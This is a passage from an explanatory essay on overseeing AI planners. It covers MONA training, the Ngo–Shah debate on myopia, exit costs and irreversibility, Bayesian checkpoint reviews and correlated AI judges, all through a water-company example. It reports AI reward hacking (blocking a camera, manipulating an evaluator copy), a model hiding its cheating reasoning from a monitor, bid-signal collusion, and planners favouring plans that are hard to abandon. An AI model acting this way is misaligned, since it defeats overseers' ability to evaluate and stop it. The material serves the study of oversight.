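The last setting was a simple game on a grid. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. Suppose the honest solution takes 10 steps and earns 0.90, while blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in takes 25 steps and earns 1.75. A system that counts all future rewards will block the camera.

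Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. They based approval on a forecast of how well an honest agent would do from each position. An agent that optimized one step at a time pushed a single box into the hole, but agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but they could still find one that was long enough for the job and too short for the exploit. Finding it was much easier for them than it would be for the developer of a water planner, because they knew what the exploit was.

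These tests are modest, since the two language tasks had only two steps each and the longer task was a toy. In another experiment, which the researchers left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including signaling through the size of their bids, but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup. Whatever the cause, ordinary training doesn't always find an exploit that would earn more reward.

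### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer looks at what an action leads to before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing the source of approval in the loan task. A copy of the model that was no longer learning finished each case, and they rated the first step by the result. The model in training could no longer cooperate with its own later self, but it learned to steer the copy, and the forbidden information again affected the decisions. This did not happen when another language model rated the first step without seeing a result.

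The overseer can choose among many kinds of approval between a pure forecast and the actual result. The table lists six, roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer bases approval on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects plans that she couldn't complete |
| How useful she expects the action to be if the planner continues | The planner may persuade her, and she still rejects plans whose value she can't see |
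| A forecast by a research team or a prediction market | The forecasters may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from an exploit |
| A simulation in which she completes the task | The planner may nudge her into completing an exploit without realising it |
| A simulation in which the planner completes the task | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training, except where the simulation leaves out something the exploit needs |
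| What happens when the planner completes the real task | The same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second basis to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. A prediction market could fail in the water company's case if traders were betting on the bacteria readings. Some might realise that joining the networks would dilute the samples, and bid up the plan for that reason.

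Independent tests of MONA seem to be scarce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid game and examines learned approval instead of approval that researchers wrote by hand. It describes the choice among these kinds of approval as an open problem, since MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. A study of the same grid game can't show how the method would work for a language model planning a ten-year project.

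### What to do with the results

This seems to conflict with what the incrementalists recommend. Lindblom's official and the fisheries managers judge a policy by its results, but MONA keeps information about results out of the planner's training. The incrementalists have a good case, because people can judge a speech better after they have seen the audience's reaction, and a business idea better after somebody has tried it.

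Much of the conflict disappears if people learn from the results but the planner isn't trained on them. Suppose stage one ends and the pipe samples come out clean. The reviewers can use that result to decide whether to continue, and the engineers can use it to correct their ideas about the network, which should improve their next forecasts. They can also give it to the planner before it proposes stage two, because a planner trained with MONA still responds to its current situation. The scientists in the cloning experiments did this when they gave GPT-5 its best results after each round. MONA only rules out going back and rewarding the planner for stage one because the samples came out clean.

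Results can still influence the planner in other ways. A developer who tries five versions of a planner and keeps the one whose plans lead to the best readings has selected by results, even if no training run used them. Reviewers may also learn from results. If they see clean readings after joining two networks, they may rate the next such proposal more highly, and a developer may train the planner on those ratings. The misleading readings would then still affect the planner, though later and more weakly. The engineers can make this less likely by finding out why the readings improved. If they cut open a pipe and find the deposits intact, they will rate proposals to join networks lower.

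They could also keep some of their tests out of training, so that the planner doesn't learn to get past them. OpenAI's model learned to do this when researchers penalised its reasoning about cheating. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

An overseer who approves steps on foresight alone, however, gives up one defence against flattery. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people should see a simulation of the consequences of an AI system's advice before they rate it, so that pleasant but bad advice scores poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of this defence because they think other methods can deal with flattery and that exploits spread over several steps are harder to catch.

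### Large steps and lost plans

MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits inside one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough for overseers to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable planner, the right size might be tiny, and nobody knows how tiny. A step that looks small because it takes only a few minutes, such as opening a valve between two water networks, may also have large effects.

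A short-sighted planner can also arrive at an exploit by accident. Suppose the overseer approves joining two networks for a good reason, such as keeping water flowing when a pump fails. If this also dilutes the samples, a later step might take advantage of the dilution. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't prove that MONA rules out exploits of any particular length, but they think accidental exploits are much less dangerous than ones the training has searched for.

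The method also rejects some good plans. Suppose a new chemistry would be worth 98 points in the simulated network, but the overseer can't see why it would work and forecasts 20. Training will favour the scrubbing she rated at 60. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible for a system trained this way to learn.

How much a developer loses depends on how well the overseer forecasts. In theory, MONA would produce the best possible plans if her forecasts were perfect. If her forecasts correctly predicted what would happen when a given expert took over after each action, the plans would be at least as good as that expert's, as measured by the reward. So MONA can improve on human experts, but only to the extent that someone can foresee the results of its actions.

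Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still notice and correct most exploits before serious harm occurred, and should try better monitoring first. They would use MONA earlier where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all, as might be the case with a public water supply.

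### Ngo's doubts about short-sighted training

Richard Ngo criticised this kind of training in 2020, a year before his discussion with Yudkowsky. He thought it would make systems much harder to train and doubted that it would make them safer.

He objected on practical grounds that the overseer must understand in advance every method she wants the system to learn. He thought that if people had needed to know the value of each of AlphaGo's moves before rewarding it, such a program would have come years or decades later.

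He also pointed out that a developer can turn any set of approval ratings into ordinary rewards that favour the same behaviour. Suppose the overseer rates the planner's first action at 8, and the best action after it at 5. The developer can give the first action a reward of 3 and the next one a reward of 5. An ordinary planner that adds up its rewards then values the first action at 8, as the overseer did. A planner that scores well under either kind of training may have to think about the distant future, since it has to predict the ratings of an overseer who does. A system trained on short-term rewards may therefore still think about the long term.

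*Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic thinking. It argues that a short-sighted system could still turn out deceptive in several ways, even though deceiving an overseer often means giving up reward now to get more later. Short-sightedness also doesn't prevent plain mistakes. A system that tries to imitate people might see somebody buy paperclips, conclude that people acquire paperclips, and turn everything it can reach into paperclips.

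As an example of manipulation, Ngo describes a system that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail, she in effect reads the propaganda and may be persuaded by it. If she can't, she is safe from it, but she may also be unable to supervise a system that is building a rocket, because the choice of a bolt today depends on parts the system will make months later.

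Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. He defended the training because a small error in a reward can make a disastrous strategy the best one, while a small error in approval rarely does. In an experiment with a boat-racing game, a program learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Shah argued that a person rating each move would not have approved of the circling. Ngo replied that people judge actions by predicting their outcomes anyway, so they might as well look at the outcomes.

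Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that they disagreed mainly about whether people can rate an action other than by estimating how good its consequences are. Shah thought people plausibly could if the overseer was more capable than the system in training, perhaps because other AI systems helped her. Ngo had mainly been considering such an overseer too, and thought the answer would depend on how that help worked. Shah accepted that short-sighted training might have little advantage if the system was more capable than its overseer. The water engineers are less capable than the AI system they oversee unless somebody helps them.

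Ngo also considered letting a whole sequence of actions finish before rating each one. He thought this would make the overseer's job easier but leave her more open to manipulation, and the loan experiment with simulated results supports that worry. He doubted that short-sighted training would be any safer. The main experiments count against this doubt, because training with the same ratings produced honest or dishonest behaviour depending on whether later rewards were credited to earlier actions. These experiments don't show whether a planner trained this way could compete with others on a hard task, or what it would be thinking while it worked.

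### A rule for operators

The water company did not train its planner, and the planner's developer may have used ordinary reinforcement learning. The operators can still apply a similar standard to the plan. They should carry out a stage only if it would be worth having without the later stages, or if the reviewers can say what it is for.

A stage can meet the first condition without anyone understanding the theory behind it. If a trial in one district shows that the new chemistry cleans the pipe walls and does no detectable harm, customers there have cleaner pipes even if the plan goes no further. When the company decides whether the stage is worth having, it should count the cost of stopping there but not any benefits that depend on stage two.

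Other stages make sense only as preparation for later ones. A half-built treatment works is of no use by itself, but engineers can explain what its foundations are for. To meet the second condition, reviewers should be able to explain the stage in their own words rather than repeat the planner's explanation, say what they expect to see afterwards, and describe how they would use the stage if the planner gave them no more help. Developers might make this easier by training planners to leave the work in a state from which other people can continue it.

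The rule is weaker than MONA because it filters plans without changing what the planner has learned to pursue. A planner that has learned to win approval may be very good at giving reviewers a plausible purpose for each step. A useful stage can also prepare an exploit. For example, the programming model's tests were correct and useful, but they made bad code look good. Reviewers therefore have to apply the rule again to the next stage, using evidence that the planner didn't produce.

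Under this rule, the water company could try the chemistry in one district but would not join the networks. The engineers can't identify any benefit from joining them, and they can't follow the only explanation of its purpose. They could ask the planner for a smaller experiment that would let them observe the interaction. If no such experiment exists and the planner is right, the company will have turned down a cure.

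## When early steps commit the operators to later ones

A stage can meet the rule for operators and still make the plan harder to abandon. Suppose the engineers can explain why they want a trial of the new chemistry, and customers in the district get cleaner pipes. During the trial, crews scrap the old dosing equipment to make room for the new. The reviewers can still vote to stop at the checkpoint, but stopping would mean buying the old equipment again.

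The case for staging depends on reviewers being able to stop the plan and leave things in an acceptable state. The earlier calculation of staging's value assumed that they could do this without loss.

### Measuring commitment

A stage commits the operators to the plan to the extent that it makes leaving worse. The size of the commitment is the value of their best course if they leave the plan before the stage, minus the value of their best course if they leave after it, ignoring money already spent.

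Suppose a neighbouring city offers the water company a supply of clean water, in a deal worth 20 million to the company. The company turns it down to try stage one, and the city sells the water to a factory instead. After stage one, the company's best option outside the plan is to return to the old arrangement, which costs 5 million. The commitment is 20 − (−5) = 25 million, although the exit cost is only 5 million.

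The comparison should count only the losses that the stage causes. If the city would have sold its water to the factory anyway, stage one didn't cause the company to lose that alternative. The comparison also understates the loss when nobody knows which alternative will work, because a company with four possible remedies, unlike a company with one, can try another when the most promising one fails.

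A large commitment is sometimes acceptable. A surgeon who has opened a patient's chest has strong reasons to finish, and she accepts this because she had good grounds beforehand for thinking the operation would help, but operators who can't evaluate a plan lack such grounds.

### States from which every course fails

Commitment makes abandoning a plan worse, but continuing may still be a good choice. In some states, continuing fails too. *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama, formally defines this idea for robots. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it follows from then on.

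A robot can be certain to crash while it is still some distance from an obstacle. If its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop from a speed of 10 metres per second, and 40 metres from 20. At the higher speed, a robot 30 metres from a wall that it can't steer around will certainly crash. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, points out that the zone of certain collision grows with the square of the speed. For a machine that can stop instantly, this zone includes only states in which it has already hit something.

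LaValle distinguishes this from being trapped. A car that can't reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley can avoid a crash by stopping, but it can never get out. Similarly, a water company could reach a point where it can halt the plan without poisoning anyone but can no longer get rid of the bacteria.

Fraichard and Asama use the definition to plan motions that always leave the robot a way to avoid a collision, even with obstacles it hasn't detected yet. But it is difficult to work out which states to avoid. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either rule out too many safe states or fail to guarantee safety. Roboticists face this difficulty even though they know the laws of motion their robots obey, and the water engineers have no equivalent knowledge of their pipes.

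Operators might instead try to learn from past failures. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) did this with intensive-care patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient in a *medical dead-end* will die whatever treatments doctors choose from then on. In a *rescue state*, some sequence of treatments leads to recovery, but doctors still have to find the right treatment at every step.

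The researchers used records of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. For every four hours of care, the records gave 44 measurements and one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network estimated the lowest chance of death still achievable after each treatment, and another estimated the highest chance of recovery still achievable. Fatemi and colleagues prove that doctors can use the exact value of the first figure to limit risky treatments. For example, if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death at least 80% of the time, they would choose it no more than 20% of the time.

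They tested the networks on 2,942 patients whose records they had kept out of training. The networks red-flagged more than 12% of the treatments that dying patients received 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Among patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours at some point, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Two days before death, the networks had flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead-end, compared with 0.2% of survivors. If those last two rates applied to the whole test group, the networks would flag about eight patients who died and five who recovered.

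A red flag therefore doesn't prove that a patient is in a dead-end. The chance of death in a dead-end is 1 by definition, but the researchers raised the flag at an estimate of 0.25 because that threshold best separated the two groups. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors against treating the flags as exact, and they did not test the method at another hospital. Their records also count some patients as dead from the moment care was withdrawn, so some apparent dead-ends may reflect a decision to stop treatment.

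In 151 patients with long enough records, the estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and drugs. The treatment may have helped to push some patients towards a dead-end. But doctors also treat people more aggressively when they are getting worse, and these records aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The water company would have much less evidence to learn from, since the networks were trained on records that included more than 1,500 deaths and the company has only one water supply.

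### Destroying something, or losing the alternative

A stage most obviously commits its operators when it destroys something they would need if they abandoned the plan. For example, crews might demolish the old treatment works, delete the only records of the valve settings, or disturb deposits that nobody can put back.

Operators can also lose an alternative without damaging anything. Suppose the company stops using the old works during stage one but leaves them standing. The last two people who know how to run them retire. The firm that supplied the old disinfectant closes because it has lost its biggest customer. A permit to draw water from the river lapses after two years without use. An inspector at the checkpoint would find the old works in perfect condition, but the company could no longer run them.

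These losses are easy to miss because the plan's instructions contain nothing about retirement or permits. To find them, the engineers would have to ask what keeps the alternative available: people, supplies, land, permission and regular use. They can do this without understanding the planner's chemistry, because these questions are about the network they already run.

### Half-finished states

Sometimes stopping halfway is worse than either finishing or never having started. Economists studied this problem when planned economies began to introduce markets.

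Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, consider a reform like those in Russia from 1988 and in China earlier. Producers may sell to private firms at any price but must still sell to state firms at the official price. Suppose a tonne of timber is worth 100 to a state factory and 70 to a private workshop, and the official price is 50. Under full planning, the government sends the timber to the factory. In a full market, the factory outbids the workshop. Under the partial reform, the workshop offers 60 and the factory can offer only 50, so the timber goes to the workshop, and its use is worth 30 less than under either complete system.

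The water company could face something similar after joining its two networks. While the networks are separate, contamination in one can't reach the other. Once they are joined, bacteria can move through both, and the new works that would treat all the water haven't been built yet. Reviewers who would never have chosen the finished plan might reasonably complete it to end that risk.

Gradual reform is still sometimes better. *On the speed of economic reform*, a paper from the Bank of Finland, estimates that new reforms reduce growth at first, that accumulated past reforms raise it, and that reversals lower it. In its model, when the right path is uncertain, even a fairly small chance of having to reverse is enough to favour gradual reform. So the operators have to weigh how bad the halfway state is against how likely they are to turn back. If they can't judge the plan, they should expect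 to turn back fairly often, and they need a halfway state they could live in for years.

### Interests and habits

A stage may change what people want to do next even if it leaves all equipment and permits in place. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) compare rapid and gradual reform in a model of eastern Europe's move to a market economy. They conclude that gradual reform may be easier to start, and that governments should order its steps so that each creates supporters for the next.

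An earlier working paper with the same title, *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1993), adds that gradual reform may be harder to reverse once it is under way. If a government changes everything at once, investors may wait to see whether the changes last. When gradual reform leads them to invest sooner, their investments make reversal more costly. This would suit a reformer who fears that the next government will undo everything, but it should concern operators who divide a plan into stages to keep their right to stop, because the staging itself may make stopping harder.

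In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh catalogued ways in which one decision can make another more likely. He was interested in cases where someone might like the first decision but would oppose the second. One way is for the first decision to lower the cost of the second. A city council that would refuse to pay for a whole surveillance system may approve street cameras to deter robbery. Later, it needs to buy only the facial recognition software. Similarly, the water company's stage two would look cheaper if stage one had already laid the largest pipes.

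Other mechanisms work through opinion and power. People may take the existence of a rule as evidence that it is justified, so a policy gains support by being in force. They may also ignore a series of changes because each is too small to bother about. A decision can strengthen the groups who favour the next one, as when a programme creates an agency whose staff depend on it. Volokh also describes people who would accept either end of a range but dislike the middle, such as voters who would rather legalise a drug or enforce the ban strictly than keep a ban that everybody ignores. This resembles half-finished reform, except that here the halfway state commits people to a further step because enough of them dislike it.

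Volokh's examples show how these slopes could work, but not how often they do. Some of these slopes also involve good reasons. If stage one has made stage two cheaper, the reviewers should take that into account. The danger is that they approved stage one expecting to consider stage two afresh, but by then the contractors, the new staff and the builders of a housing estate that relies on the joined network all want stage two to go ahead.

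### Positions that only the planner can handle

After a stage, the operators may still have every physical option they had before but not know how to use them. This happened to human Go players who borrowed AlphaGo's opening moves and then didn't know how to continue. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem in chess by repeatedly interrupting a strong program and letting a weak one take over.

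Each side had one strong and one weak program. The strong one was a small version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human play, usually in a version trained on the games of players weaker than about 80% of those on a popular chess site. In the *tag team* format, a coin toss before every move decided which of the two would play it, and they could not consult each other. In the *hand and brain* format, the strong program chose a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chose which move to make with it.

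Leela chooses moves that would be best if strong players continued the game. The researchers built three programs that allow for a weak partner instead:

- the *tree* program searches ahead using Maia's own judgement of moves and positions
- the *expector* looks two moves ahead, one by each side, considers who might make them, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning
- the *attuned* program is a version of Leela that the researchers trained further on games played by mixed teams

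With Maia as the weak partner on both sides, all three programs beat Leela in both formats. Counting a draw as half a win, the expector did best in the tag team with 66.5%, and the tree program did best in hand and brain with 60%. But all three were much worse than Leela at ordinary chess. Playing alone against it, the tag-team versions of the expector and the attuned program scored 14% and 12.5%, and the tree program scored 0.5%.

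The expector played slightly worse moves itself to get better ones from its weak partner. On average, each of its moves reduced the chance of winning by 0.21 percentage points more than Leela's did, but each of its partner's moves reduced it by 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner. Maia, which is also weak, lost when it took the strong program's place, so weakness alone was not enough to produce this effect.

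Some of the advantage came from setting traps, since all three programs led the opposing team's weak player into more mistakes. The expector and the tree program also helped their own partner play a better next move. The attuned program showed no such short-term effect, and its benefits to its partner seem to have come over the longer course of the game. A water company has no opponent to trap, so the winning margins overstate what it could gain from a planner that leaves its operators in manageable situations.

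The programs also didn't help every weak player. The researchers paired a version of the expector with imitations of 23 individual people, and it won clearly with 18. The median score was 53.3%. Programs designed for a stronger version of Maia also worked with the weaker one, but programs designed for the weaker version didn't always work with the stronger one. Programs designed for Maia lost when their partner was a different kind of program of about the same strength. Training a planner to leave work that "a competent engineer" could continue may therefore not help the engineers at this particular company. Hamade and colleagues used imitations throughout and left tests with human players for later.

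A chess handover is also brief, because the strong program may return on the next move. If the water company stops using its planner after stage one, the engineers will have to run the network alone for decades. But they can pause and run tests, while a chess player has to move.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard it is for people to follow a strong program's advice exactly. He took about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and had the program Stockfish work out the best line of play from each. His formula for the chance that a player finds the best move is

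p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Here Δ is how much better the best move is than the second best, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ depends on the player's skill. Barthelemy set Δ₀ to 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the best move is better by half a pawn, an expert finds it 99% of the time and a beginner 62%. Over eight such moves in a row, counting both sides, the expert has about a 95% chance of finding the whole line and the beginner about 2%. A program may therefore correctly rate a position as winning when most people couldn't win it.

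The formula exaggerates the problem when two moves are equally good, because it gives the player only a 50% chance of choosing the "best" one, although either would do. Barthelemy also derived these difficulties from a model and did not watch people play. The water engineers mainly need to know what happens when they depart from the plan. They can safely take over a treatment that works anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre, but one that works only between 0.98 and 1.02, at a level the planner recalculates every hour, commits the company to keeping the planner.

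### Exit cost in the water company's calculation

In the earlier example, staging is worth 14 million if the reviewers let through 10% of bad plans (q = 0.1). Now suppose that stopping after stage one costs a further s million. Good and bad plans are equally likely, and the reviewers reject 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, so the company stops half of the time. Starting the plan is therefore worth

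14 − 0.5s.

This falls to zero when s is 28. If separating the networks and restoring the old chemistry would cost more than that, the company shouldn't start.

Once it has started, the comparison is different. Only one in ten of the plans that fail the review is good. Continuing after a failed review is therefore worth

0.1 × 70 − 0.9 × 150 = −128.

The company should still stop if stopping costs less than 128. If it costs more, the reviewers should continue even though they are fairly sure the plan is bad.

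| Exit cost (s) | Value of starting the plan | Best response to a failed review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14 | Stop |
| 10 | +9 | Stop |
| 28 | 0 | Stop |
| 60 | −16 | Stop |
| 128 | −50 | Either |
| 200 | −50 | Continue |

If the exit cost is above 128, the company continues whether the plan passes or fails, so the checkpoint doesn't affect the decision. Starting is then worth −50, the same as committing to both stages on the first day. Reviewers who continue after a failure do so because it is the smaller of two losses, not because of the money already spent, and better reviewers would make the same choice.

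A planner could therefore get a bad plan carried out even when reviewers judge it correctly. Suppose two plans lead to equally good final readings, but stopping after stage one causes a loss of 10 under the first and 200 under the second. Reviewers stop the first plan half the time and never stop the second. A search that multiplies each plan's score by its chance of being finished will rate the second twice as highly. This can happen without the planner hiding anything, and lowering q would not help.

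The company may also be uncertain about s. If exit is equally likely to cost 0 or 80 million, starting is worth −6 million on average, and the company should refuse. If it could learn the exit cost first, it would start only if exit was free. That would be worth 14 million half of the time, or 7 million on average, so the company should be willing to pay up to 7 million for the information.

### Labels for single actions

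Researchers have begun to label the actions of AI agents, systems that act through software tools, by how easily people can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes. Some actions change nothing outside the agent, like reading a file. Some are exactly reversible, like creating a file that somebody can delete. Others are *compensable*, like booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee. The rest are irreversible, like deleting the only copy of some data. They argue that better planning cannot remove the losses from actions that someone later needs to undo, so developers should change the tools or put irreversible actions later.

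Labeling actions by how hard they are to undo can reduce the work lost when operators leave a plan. In simulated office tasks, Zhai and colleagues changed the instructions after an agent had started work. In one setup, the agent looked for its earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicted with the new instructions and redid the work only from there. A language model rated the results 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything and started again. Redoing only part of the work discarded an average of fewer than one completed action per run, compared with more than 11 for starting again.

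This method assumes that a series of actions fits the new instructions as long as each compensable or irreversible action in it does. That assumption fails for water pipes. Crews can open a valve or start a new disinfectant and later undo either step. But if they do both at once, the changed flow and chemistry may loosen deposits that neither step would have disturbed alone, so the combination should not be labeled "reversible" even though each step is.

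Zhai and colleagues also score a task by the share of its tools that are harmless or exactly reversible. A task with 19 reversible tools and one irreversible tool would score 0.95, even if the irreversible tool demolished the old waterworks.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and the same tool can fall into different classes depending on how the agent uses it. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as undoing an action, such as whether it is still reversible if an outsider may have noticed it.

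They also found a case where the order of actions matters. Reading a private file may be harmless, and so may opening a web page, but an agent that reads the file first can leak it through the page. They replayed recorded tests in which attackers had misled an agent, and could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. A rule requiring approval before any change would have caught 18 of these actions, while a rule based also on what the agent had read caught all 29. The improvement depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

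Labels on single actions are most useful for finding steps that destroy something. They would not show that a supplier was about to close, that a housing estate would come to depend on the plan, or that only the planner could run the result. To find these other kinds of commitment, the reviewers have to look at the situation a whole stage would leave behind.

### Tests before each stage

Before approving a stage, the reviewers can ask someone who would have to reverse it how much money and how many months that would take. Crews should then test the reversal on a small scale by switching one district to the new chemistry, running it for a few months and switching back.

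Rehearsal matters because undo instructions are often wrong. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the standard way to undo a saved change in a version-control program worked in ordinary cases but lost information if the user was merging two versions. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake but also erased whatever a colleague had written since the copy was saved. The water company's rehearsal should therefore include changes that other people make in the meantime. For example, if a hospital has adjusted its dialysis filters to the new chemistry, returning to the old chemistry could harm patients.

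The company should also find out whether anyone else could take over from the planner. The reviewers could describe the expected state of the network after stage one and ask their own engineers to run it in a simulation without the planner. A different AI system could also try, but the engineers' attempt matters more because they would have to take over, and the chess programs that worked with one weak partner often failed with another. If the reviewers choose the handover date at random and don't tell the planner, it can't make the network easy to take over only on that date.

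Etzioni's advice to put irreversible steps late applies to any step that commits the operators. For example, the company could build the new works before it closes the old ones. Some plans are hard to order this way, because only the committing step provides the needed information or because the new works are useless until the networks are joined. The reviewers should then treat that step as the real decision and demand as much evidence for it as for the whole plan.

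Operators need to check a plan's dates against one another. In the earlier example, lead took 18 months to reach the taps and the reviewers met every six months. Suppose it also takes nine months to restart the old works. In the worst case, lead appears just after a meeting, so the company needs to keep the old works usable for 18 + 6 + 9 = 33 months after the change. If a contract has them demolished in month 12, they will be gone before anyone knows they are needed. The company may be committed even earlier, on the last day it can cancel the contract.

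Keeping an exit open costs money, and the calculation gives a rough limit on how much to spend. The company stops half of the time, so cutting the exit cost by 1 million is worth half a million when it decides whether to start. Paying 5 million to keep the old works running would be worthwhile if that lowered the exit cost from 40 million to 20 million. But the plan's expected value would only rise from −6 million to −1 million, so the company still shouldn't start it.

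Joining the two networks may fail these tests before anyone has judged the plan. The company can't rehearse separating the whole networks without first joining them, and a trial on a few streets may not disturb the deposits in the same way. Unless the engineers find other evidence that separating the networks would cost less than 28 million, they have no basis for relying on the checkpoint after stage one.

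## What a review at a checkpoint can reveal

If the water company finds that it could separate its networks again at little cost, the checkpoint after stage one can protect it, provided the reviewers can tell a bad plan from a good one. Suppose the bacteria readings after stage one are clean, as the planner forecast. Before drawing a conclusion about the plan, the reviewers should ask what they would have seen if it were bad.

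For a good plan and a harmful one, Bayes' theorem gives

odds after the result = odds before it × P(result if good) / P(result if harmful).

The odds are the chance that the plan is good divided by the chance that it is harmful. If a good plan and a harmful plan would each produce clean readings 90% of the time, a clean stage multiplies the reviewers' odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, and so leaves them unchanged. A second clean stage also leaves them unchanged. The result may have astonished the engineers, but it isn't evidence for the good plan if the harmful one was equally likely to produce it.

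Reviewers learn slowly from results that are almost as likely when a plan fails as when it works. In the earlier example, the chance of a clean reading was 0.9 if the plan cleaned the pipes and 0.8 if it only diluted the contamination. Each clean reading multiplies the odds that the pipes are clean by 1.125, so reviewers who began at even odds would need 19 of them to become 90% sure. This count holds only if the readings are independent, which 19 weekly readings of the same diluted water would not be.

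### Good forecasts and good aims

When a plan passes a stage, it is less likely to be ineffective. Suppose the reviewers initially give the plan a 50% chance of being good, a 40% chance of being ineffective and a 10% chance of being harmful. Suppose also that good and harmful plans each pass a stage 90% of the time, and ineffective ones 20% of the time.

| Stages passed | Good | Ineffective | Harmful |
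|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 72.6% | 12.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 3.2% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | under 0.1% | 16.7% |

Each stage that goes well should make the reviewers more confident that the plan is good. But the chance that the plan is harmful also rises, because success rules out ineffective plans but not harmful ones. However many stages go well, a good plan remains only five times as likely as a harmful one.

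Harmful plans may pass more often than good ones if the planner chose them partly for how they would look to reviewers. If harmful plans pass each stage 99% of the time and good plans pass 90% of the time, passing ten stages lowers the odds that a plan is good from 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

Suppose the planner predicted that the bacteria count in one district would rise for three weeks and then fall by 80%. The rise happened, though none of the engineers had expected it. This is strong evidence that the planner understands how water and bacteria move through the network. But it would need the same understanding to dilute the samples convincingly, so the successful forecast is not evidence about its aim. A failed forecast would give the reviewers less reason to believe the planner's other forecasts, including the ones about safety, whatever its aim.

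People judge human contractors by their early work, often sensibly. A dishonest builder tends to cut corners from the start, so sound foundations are some evidence of honesty. Good early results are similar evidence about an AI planner only if bad plans tend to go wrong early, which is least likely when the planner has searched for plans that pass review.

### Three reviews with one blind spot

The company might try to make up for a weak review by adding more reviews. Suppose each review has a false pass rate of 0.3, about the level at which staging stopped being worthwhile in the earlier calculation. If three reviews make their mistakes independently, together they let through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of bad plans. If they all miss the same bad plans, they still let through 30%.

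Most panels probably fall somewhere between. Suppose that no reviewer can detect 20% of bad plans, perhaps because everyone relies on the same readings, and that each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each reviewer alone still passes 30% of bad plans. Three together pass just over 20%, and even a hundred could not get below 20%. With more reviews, the company also rejects more good plans. If each review independently passes 90% of good plans, only 73% pass all three.

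A company short of experts might ask several AI systems to review the plan. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two styles of instruction each, had a ρ of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were much more accurate, at 91–93%. But their ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times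 as often as independent judges would.

The effective number measures how much information the votes carry, not how often the majority is right. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models carried as much information as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. A low correlation between votes does not guarantee a reliable majority either. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim simulated a weakness that only some judges shared, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority became less reliable.

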